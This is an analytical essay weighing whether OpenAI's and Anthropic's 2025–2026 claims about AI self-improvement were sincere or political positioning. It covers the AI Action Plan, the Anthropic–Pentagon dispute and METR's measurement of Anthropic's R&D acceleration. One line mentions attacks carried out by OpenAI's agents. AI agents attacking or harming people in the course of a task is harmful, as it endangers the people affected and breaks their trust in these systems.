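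Critics disagree about how badly Anthropic needed the money. *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* (Heffernan, 2026) describes a technology industry in trouble despite the excitement over Anthropic's valuation. Karpf reports that the company had two profitable quarters in a row and was winning the AI race. His account makes desperation a less likely motive, though a successful company also wants a high share price.

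The theory that the claims were made to impress investors explains the claims better than it explains the policy requests. *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents showed the company was worried about its regulatory future. If regulation could reduce profits, a chief executive who wanted only to impress investors could praise his company's automated research without also proposing a law that might stop it. He might hope the proposal would make the company look responsible, but that is a much less direct way to sell shares.

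OpenAI also made claims about self-improvement when no stock listing was imminent. In September, Altman called going public then "ill-advised", according to an editor's note on Stoller's essay. OpenAI still needed private investors, so this weakens the link between such claims and stock listings more than the link between the claims and fundraising in general.

### What the AI Action Plan adopted

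The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a good test of the fourth premise for 2025, because the companies wrote their March filings to influence it. The plan grants several of their requests in whole or in part. The table compares these requests with the plan and with what the administration had done or said before the companies filed.

| Request in March 2025 | Who asked | In the plan? | Administration's earlier position |
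|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centers and power | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Declared an energy emergency in January; created an energy council in February |
| A target of 50 gigawatts of new power | Anthropic | No | No such target |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Partly; agencies would consider state AI rules when awarding money | Vance attacked "onerous regulation" in February |
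| Federal testing for national-security risks | Anthropic | Yes, in partnership with developers | Revoked Biden's order on sharing test results |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Partly; more enforcement, but nothing on the H20 | Restricted chip technology in Trump's first term |
| More AI exports to friendly countries | OpenAI | Yes, as packages of chips, models and software | Reviewing Biden's policies |
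| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Meta | No | None stated |

The White House favored the first of these policies before it received any filings. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and set up the National Energy Dominance Council on February 14, three weeks before Anthropic filed. The plan proposes exempting routine data center work from full environmental review and considering a nationwide water permit for data centers. IAPP judged that the plan went further on permits than the commenters had suggested. If officials had only been rewarding the companies for their arguments, they would have had little reason to go beyond what the companies requested.

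The White House adopted a weaker policy on state laws than OpenAI wanted. In its plan, it told agencies to limit some AI funding if a state's rules might make the money less effective, but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan doesn't include OpenAI's proposal to exchange voluntary cooperation for protection from state rules.

The plan also quotes Vice President Vance's warning in February 2025 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Vance made this capture argument a month before the companies filed, so a company hoping for burdensome rules from this White House had good reason to expect suspicion.

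Federal testing is the change that Anthropic is most likely to have helped bring about. Anthropic had asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, and the plan gives the renamed institute, CAISI, a leading role in evaluating frontier models. But the plan justifies this testing by citing cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, risks that don't depend on AI improving itself. The plan also doesn't make public reporting on safety tests mandatory, and Anthropic wrote that it would have liked more on this.

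The plan never mentions self-improvement, AGI or superintelligence. It describes a race for "global dominance", but explains it differently from Amodei: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". On this theory, a country wins by getting its chips, models and software into wide use. According to the plan, slow adoption limits AI's potential more than a shortage of good models does.

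Two passages come closest to discussing automated AI research. One says that models "show promise in formulating hypotheses and designing experiments" and recommends automated laboratories for a list of fields that ranges from engineering to neuroscience but doesn't include AI research. The other calls for investment in new approaches to AI, without suggesting that AI systems would discover them.

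### What studies of the comments can show

Studies of the comments support a broader claim about industry influence. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared submissions from different groups and found that the plan mainly reflected private-sector priorities and gave less attention to individuals' worries about AI in daily life. But the White House may already have agreed with the companies.

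IAPP's comparison helps a little with this problem, because it separates ideas that were common among the organizations from ideas that seem to have come from the administration. The first group includes investment in data centers, energy and worker training. The second includes the fight against "woke AI", limits on money for states and the heavy emphasis on export controls. But an uncommon request can still be influential if it comes from the right company.

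None of these studies isolates claims about self-improvement. Carvão and colleagues sorted the comments into six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist" and "Safety Advocate", but a comment on automated research could fall under several of them. Two language models they tried agreed on the labels about 85% of the time. The study found that safety advocacy was largely absent from the industry's comments, with Anthropic a notable exception. If companies were tailoring their filings to please the White House, Anthropic seems to have done so less than most.

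Comments were also only one way to influence officials. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). The plan doesn't mention the argument about self-improvement, but a lobbyist could still have made it in a private meeting.

### Sacks rejects rapid takeoff

Public statements by Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, make that kind of private persuasion less likely in his case. He knew the argument about self-improvement and rejected it. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he wrote on X on August 9, 2025, 17 days after the plan came out, that "Doomer narratives were wrong".

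The full post appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that people who predicted a "rapid take-off" had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were starting to specialize. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work.

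These observations were good evidence that no company had gained a large lead by August 2025. They were weaker evidence about the future, because a compounding lead can stay small for a long time before it becomes large. Sacks conceded that the situation could change.

Sacks still wanted the United States to win the AI race, and he credited competition among five American companies with helping it do so. He therefore supported much of what the industry wanted while rejecting the claim that supposedly won his support. His rejection is stronger evidence against the idea that developers made the claim to win government support than its absence from the plan.

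His view changed little afterward. After Altman predicted an automated AI researcher by 2028, Sacks suggested that people were reassessing the story of imminent AGI, according to a summary of his podcast conversation *Replay 2025*. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States. By September he thought the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

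Sacks was only one adviser, and other officials may have found the claims more convincing. The administration took several steps on advanced AI in 2026, after the companies had begun to stress self-improvement. But those steps also followed the attacks by OpenAI's agents and the release of models that were good at hacking, so it is hard to tell what prompted them.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the critics on October 15, 2026. He considers all the stories of a corporate plot clearly false, including those about hype, distraction and regulatory capture. He thinks the regulatory capture story is the most popular. His reply is about warnings that AI could destroy humanity, so it applies only indirectly to claims about self-improvement.

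His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Two of the three scientists known as the "godfathers of AI", Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the dangers. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

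Alexander also points to people who left the companies at great personal cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

This is good evidence against some versions of the capture and investor arguments, which assume that the companies invented the danger. It also weakens the fourth premise, because officials who took the danger seriously might have been listening to Hinton or Bengio. But it doesn't refute Karpf's argument, because a company can propose the response that suits it best even when the danger is real. The survey results he cites also don't show how many researchers expect AI to automate AI research, or expect a small national lead to become decisive.

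Alexander next argues that the companies' leaders had the same worries before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a 62-page debate in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate, an early form of the idea in his 2026 essays. This evidence counts most heavily against the investor version, since Amodei couldn't have been promoting shares in a company he had not yet founded. It is weaker evidence against the capture and support versions, because a long-held belief could later become useful.

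The defense that works for Amodei doesn't apply to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of the two OpenAI leaders who called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026. In 2017, an adviser whom Amodei had hired outlined how OpenAI might form a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. By the adviser's account, which Alexander quotes from The New Yorker, Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. He may have changed his mind since then.

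Alexander's remaining claim, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", applies to all three versions because it concerns what the companies could expect to gain. It is most convincing against the support version, at least in 2025, when a company that wanted help from Sacks would have done better to talk about jobs and exports than about self-improving AI. It also counts somewhat against the investor version, because a company would not normally try to attract investors by proposing limits on its own product.

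The claim is least convincing as a response to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can benefit from a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals more. Capture can also happen without a plot, since an executive who sincerely believes in his company's safety practices will naturally want the government to require them of everyone else.

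## What the positioning reading predicts, and how the predictions fared

The timing and setting of a company's warnings about self-improving AI are better evidence of its motives than the text, because a sincere executive and a calculating one could publish the same warning. If companies issue them mainly to win government favor, the warnings should cluster around requests to officials and fade when officials can't or won't help.

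A rival explanation, the research reading, is that companies make these claims when they see AI speeding up their own work. Both explanations can be partly right, since a company can use a true claim to win favors, but they differ on what prompts the claims. The table compares the research reading with two versions of the positioning reading: support, in which companies want government help, and capture, in which they want rules that burden rivals more than themselves.

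| Question | Support version | Capture version | Research reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the claims loudest? | In requests for power, money and contracts | In proposals for new rules | In reports on the companies' own research |
| Does the wording follow the party in power? | Yes | Yes | No more than in other lobbying |
| Do companies with the same needs make the same claims? | Yes | Only leading developers do | Only those seeing the same speedup do |
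| Do the claims fade when officials are hostile or have granted the favor? | Yes | Only if nobody in power might pass the rules | No |
| Do they come with costly acts? | Rarely | If rivals would bear more of the cost | Sometimes |
| What do they track? | Chances to win support | Chances to shape rules | Measured progress |

Anyone deriving these predictions in December 2026 already knows most of the record, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the positioning reading than a correct forecast would have been.

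### Where the claims appeared

The support version of the positioning reading fits the 2025 evidence poorly, because OpenAI and Anthropic left automated AI research out of their March filings, and OpenAI left it out again when it asked for power and tax credits in October.

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media in 2026 after Anthropic published figures on its engineers' productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic published these figures in a paper for a general audience, and did not ask for chips, power or money in it.

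OpenAI released its own figures on the Sunday of a holiday weekend in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher was spending over $600 a day on computing for agents. By its own metrics, OpenAI had also met its goal of building an AI research intern by September.

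The company also included less flattering findings. More than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning. These details are useful to other researchers but would weaken a sales pitch to officials.

Still, OpenAI was quick to ask for rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety frameworks in a companion post, and three days later the company asked Congress for binding national rules. These requests fit both the capture version and the research reading, because a company that saw its research accelerating would also have a new reason to want rules.

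### Wording and the party in power

OpenAI's vocabulary changed more than its requests after Trump succeeded Biden. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security. OpenAI welcomed its "essential guardrails" and agreed that the country needed more chips, power generation and data centers. Five months later, OpenAI asked the Trump White House for help with much the same things, but now it wrote about freedom, and by October 2025 about American "dominance".

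Some of the language stayed the same. Under Biden, The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* had noted the company's emphasis on American leadership. OpenAI wrote about democratic values under both presidents, and its later OpenAI for Countries program promoted "U.S.-built democratic AI". In its principles for national-security partnerships, OpenAI warned that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power", a warning with no obvious appeal to the government in office.

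OpenAI adapted its words to its audience, as most companies seeking something from a government would. But it made self-improvement prominent in 2026, more than a year after Trump took office, so the change of party can't explain that.

### Companies with the same needs

Google, Microsoft and Meta need electricity, permits and chips at least as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If self-improvement were mainly an argument for getting those things, all five companies should use it. But Google asked for power in 2025 without making that argument, and the clearest public claims of self-improvement in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, but they were endorsing another company's warning rather than reporting a speedup of their own.

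This is evidence against the support version, but it is also hard to explain on the research reading, because Google was already using AI to speed up the training of its models in 2025 and should have had something to report. Part of the explanation may be that Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their research from other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on investors who expect rapid progress. The pattern therefore fits the investor version, in which the claims are meant to attract money, better than it fits either version about government favor.

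### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, tests whether a company drops its claims when officials turn hostile. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives this sequence, based on a court opinion:

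- In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On February 24, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused on February 26.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

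The government also ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic went to court, and in August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported. Lin permanently blocked the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

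On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a related case under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling in the other case remained in effect.

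Anthropic kept talking about self-improvement during the dispute. In June, it warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, while the company was waiting for the appeals court's decision. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic made claims about self-improvement mainly to please the administration.

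Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence against the capture version. The rules Anthropic wanted would come from Congress, and a company already on bad terms with the executive branch had less to lose by asking for them. The dispute was also over weapons and surveillance, so refusing the Pentagon's terms showed that Anthropic would give up government business over a principle, but not that it was sincere about self-improving AI.

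OpenAI, by contrast, reached an agreement with the department, and wrote that it had kept control of its safety systems and protected its own red lines in the contract. Yet in June and September it made claims about automated research similar to those of the company fighting the Pentagon, so the companies' relationships with the Pentagon seem to explain little about the claims.

The companies didn't go silent after receiving favors either. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan promised faster permits for data centers, and four months later OpenAI first raised recursive self-improvement in its policy recommendations. But the companies still wanted more power and money, so this is not a very strict test.

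### Costly acts

Warnings about danger are weak evidence of sincerity if the speaker gives up nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI did lose time, Anthropic through a six-week training delay and OpenAI through its pauses. But Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, admitting outside evaluators, was a commitment.

In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to public bodies that oversee the government's use of AI. This gesture costs OpenAI very little because credits cost less to provide than their face value, and they also accustom officials to its products.

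*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its stock listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its own safety policy. US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such documents, so exaggerating there would have been riskier than in a blog post. Because the statement could also have attracted buyers for the shares, it is better evidence that the claim was true than that Anthropic had no commercial motive for making it.

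### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the claims follow real progress comes from METR, the nonprofit that asked the White House in March 2025 for measurements of automated AI research. In 2026, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

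METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
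| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it previously made in about 23 months. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, and METR suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent speedup look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

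*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. It understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. METR's assessment therefore supports the claim of partial acceleration but does not show that the full loop has begun.

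The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that developers now train models specifically on problems with checkable answers, so higher scores on them do not necessarily mean better research. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and abandoning failed approaches. OpenAI's finding that researchers rarely hand over planning is consistent with this result.

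#### Redactions and payment

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and according to the report, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. Outsiders can check the reasoning about benchmarks but have to trust METR about much of the rest.

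METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. Salvaggio calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic", which is misleading if it suggests a fee. But METR depends on developers' cooperation, and it acknowledges that several have given it access and tokens.

METR has criticized Anthropic despite that dependence. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and framing of a survey on model use.

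#### Understatement in August

METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements is especially useful for judging motives. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the risk report Anthropic published in August described a large speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

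A company trying to impress officials would be more likely to exaggerate, but Anthropic had a reason to prefer a lower number. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low.

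Cotra also estimated that researchers would have to improve methods two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. For example, if methods had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast.

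Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments, so speeding up researchers' work alone has a limited effect. In Cotra's simple model, the speedup in labor is the square of the speedup in methods, so methods improving two to three times as fast would imply a labor speedup of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is roughly in line with METR's result.

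Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had already estimated in July from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old.

#### Progress or the political calendar

Outsiders could not see much of this acceleration at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Later data on internal models did not fit that view. Claims that looked like hype to outsiders in the summer could therefore have been reasonable to people inside the companies.

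The order of events also favors the research reading. OpenAI and Anthropic left the claim out in March 2025, when the White House was asking for ideas. The faster period that METR measured began around October 2025, and OpenAI first discussed recursive self-improvement in a policy paper that November. The companies made their strongest claims in 2026, after months of faster progress at Anthropic.

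But Altman set his target date for an automated researcher in October 2025, before there was much acceleration to observe, so the date was more a plan than an observation. The timing in the fall of 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the midterm elections, METR's report and Anthropic's stock listing all came within about two weeks. People selling Anthropic's shares presumably welcomed METR's finding that the company had roughly doubled its pace.

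### How the predictions fared

| Question | Support version | Capture version | Research reading | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the claims are loudest | Mostly wrong | Partly right | Mostly right | Absent in March 2025; prominent in 2026 research posts and proposals for rules |
| Wording and party | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | OpenAI changed its vocabulary, but raised self-improvement without a change of party |
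| Companies with the same needs | Mostly wrong | Partly right | Unclear | OpenAI and Anthropic made the clearest claims |
| Hostility and granted favors | Mostly wrong | Unclear | Right | Anthropic kept making claims during the Pentagon dispute |
| Costly acts | Mostly wrong | Partly right | Partly right | Real but short delays; cheap pledges |
| Progress or politics | Mostly wrong | Partly right | Mostly right | Claims grew after Anthropic's progress sped up, but also as Congress considered rules |

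Counting the entries would be misleading because several rows rely on the same events. The capture version also makes vaguer predictions than the support version, so it is harder to prove wrong.

### An illustrative update

A likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a claim is true. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by each ratio gives the new odds. The example below starts at even odds, or 1, for each version of the positioning reading.

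| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for support version | Odds for capture version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 1 | 1 |
| Omission of the claim in March 2025 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wording matched to the administration | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Requests for binding rules in 2026 | 0.4 for support, 1.2 for capture | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Odds of 0.24 equal a probability of about 19%, and odds of 0.72 equal about 42%. The ratio for the omission is low because a company relying on the claim to win favors would probably have used it when the White House invited requests. The ratio for the wording is only slightly above 1 because ordinary lobbyists also adopt their audience's vocabulary. A company seeking relief from rules would be unlikely to ask for binding ones, but one hoping to burden its rivals might well.

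All these ratios are guesses, because nobody has separate samples of sincere and calculating AI companies from which to measure how often each kind leaves out a useful claim.

The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and they aren't. The omission and the wording come from the same filings, which the same people drafted for the same audience. If the drafters avoided anything that sounded like a safety warning, they would have left out self-improvement even if they hoped to profit from the claim later, so the omission would be weak evidence. Changing its ratio from 0.4 to 1 raises the final odds to 0.6 for the support version and 1.8 for the capture version, or about 38% and 64%.

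This correction is most plausible for the capture version, because a company that wanted burdensome rules had little reason to ask this White House for them in March 2025. The starting odds also matter, since someone who began at three to one in favor of each version would end at 0.72 to 1 for support and 2.16 to 1 for capture. Either change alone leaves the support version below even odds, but the capture version rises above even odds under both.

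The calculation leaves out METR's assessment, although that assessment makes the claims of acceleration more credible. Companies can win favors with true claims as well as false ones, so the assessment should change the odds less than it would if the question were whether the companies were lying.

### Tests still to come

Democrats will hold majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, which gives the companies a new audience. The support version will look stronger if the companies start citing self-improvement mainly to justify tax credits, power projects and government contracts. If the capture version is right, they will cite it to argue for rules with high fixed costs and against exemptions for smaller developers. Under the research reading, they should give both parties the same estimates and lower them publicly if measured progress slows.

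Congress could also ask for the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. Lawmakers could review sensitive details in private, so Anthropic's concern about helping competitors would be a weaker reason to withhold them.

A harder test will come if a binding bill gets close to passing. Developers risk little by supporting strict rules while no vote is near, and OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's AI law in 2023 didn't match its public position. Developers could work against a bill without opposing it openly, for example by asking for a later start date, a narrower power to block models or protection from state laws. Lobbying reports list the subjects and the spending but not the changes a company asked for, so drafts and amendments would be more revealing. If a developer kept supporting a bill that let the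 government stop that developer's training runs, even after the provisions that hurt its rivals most were removed, that would be strong evidence against both versions of the positioning reading.
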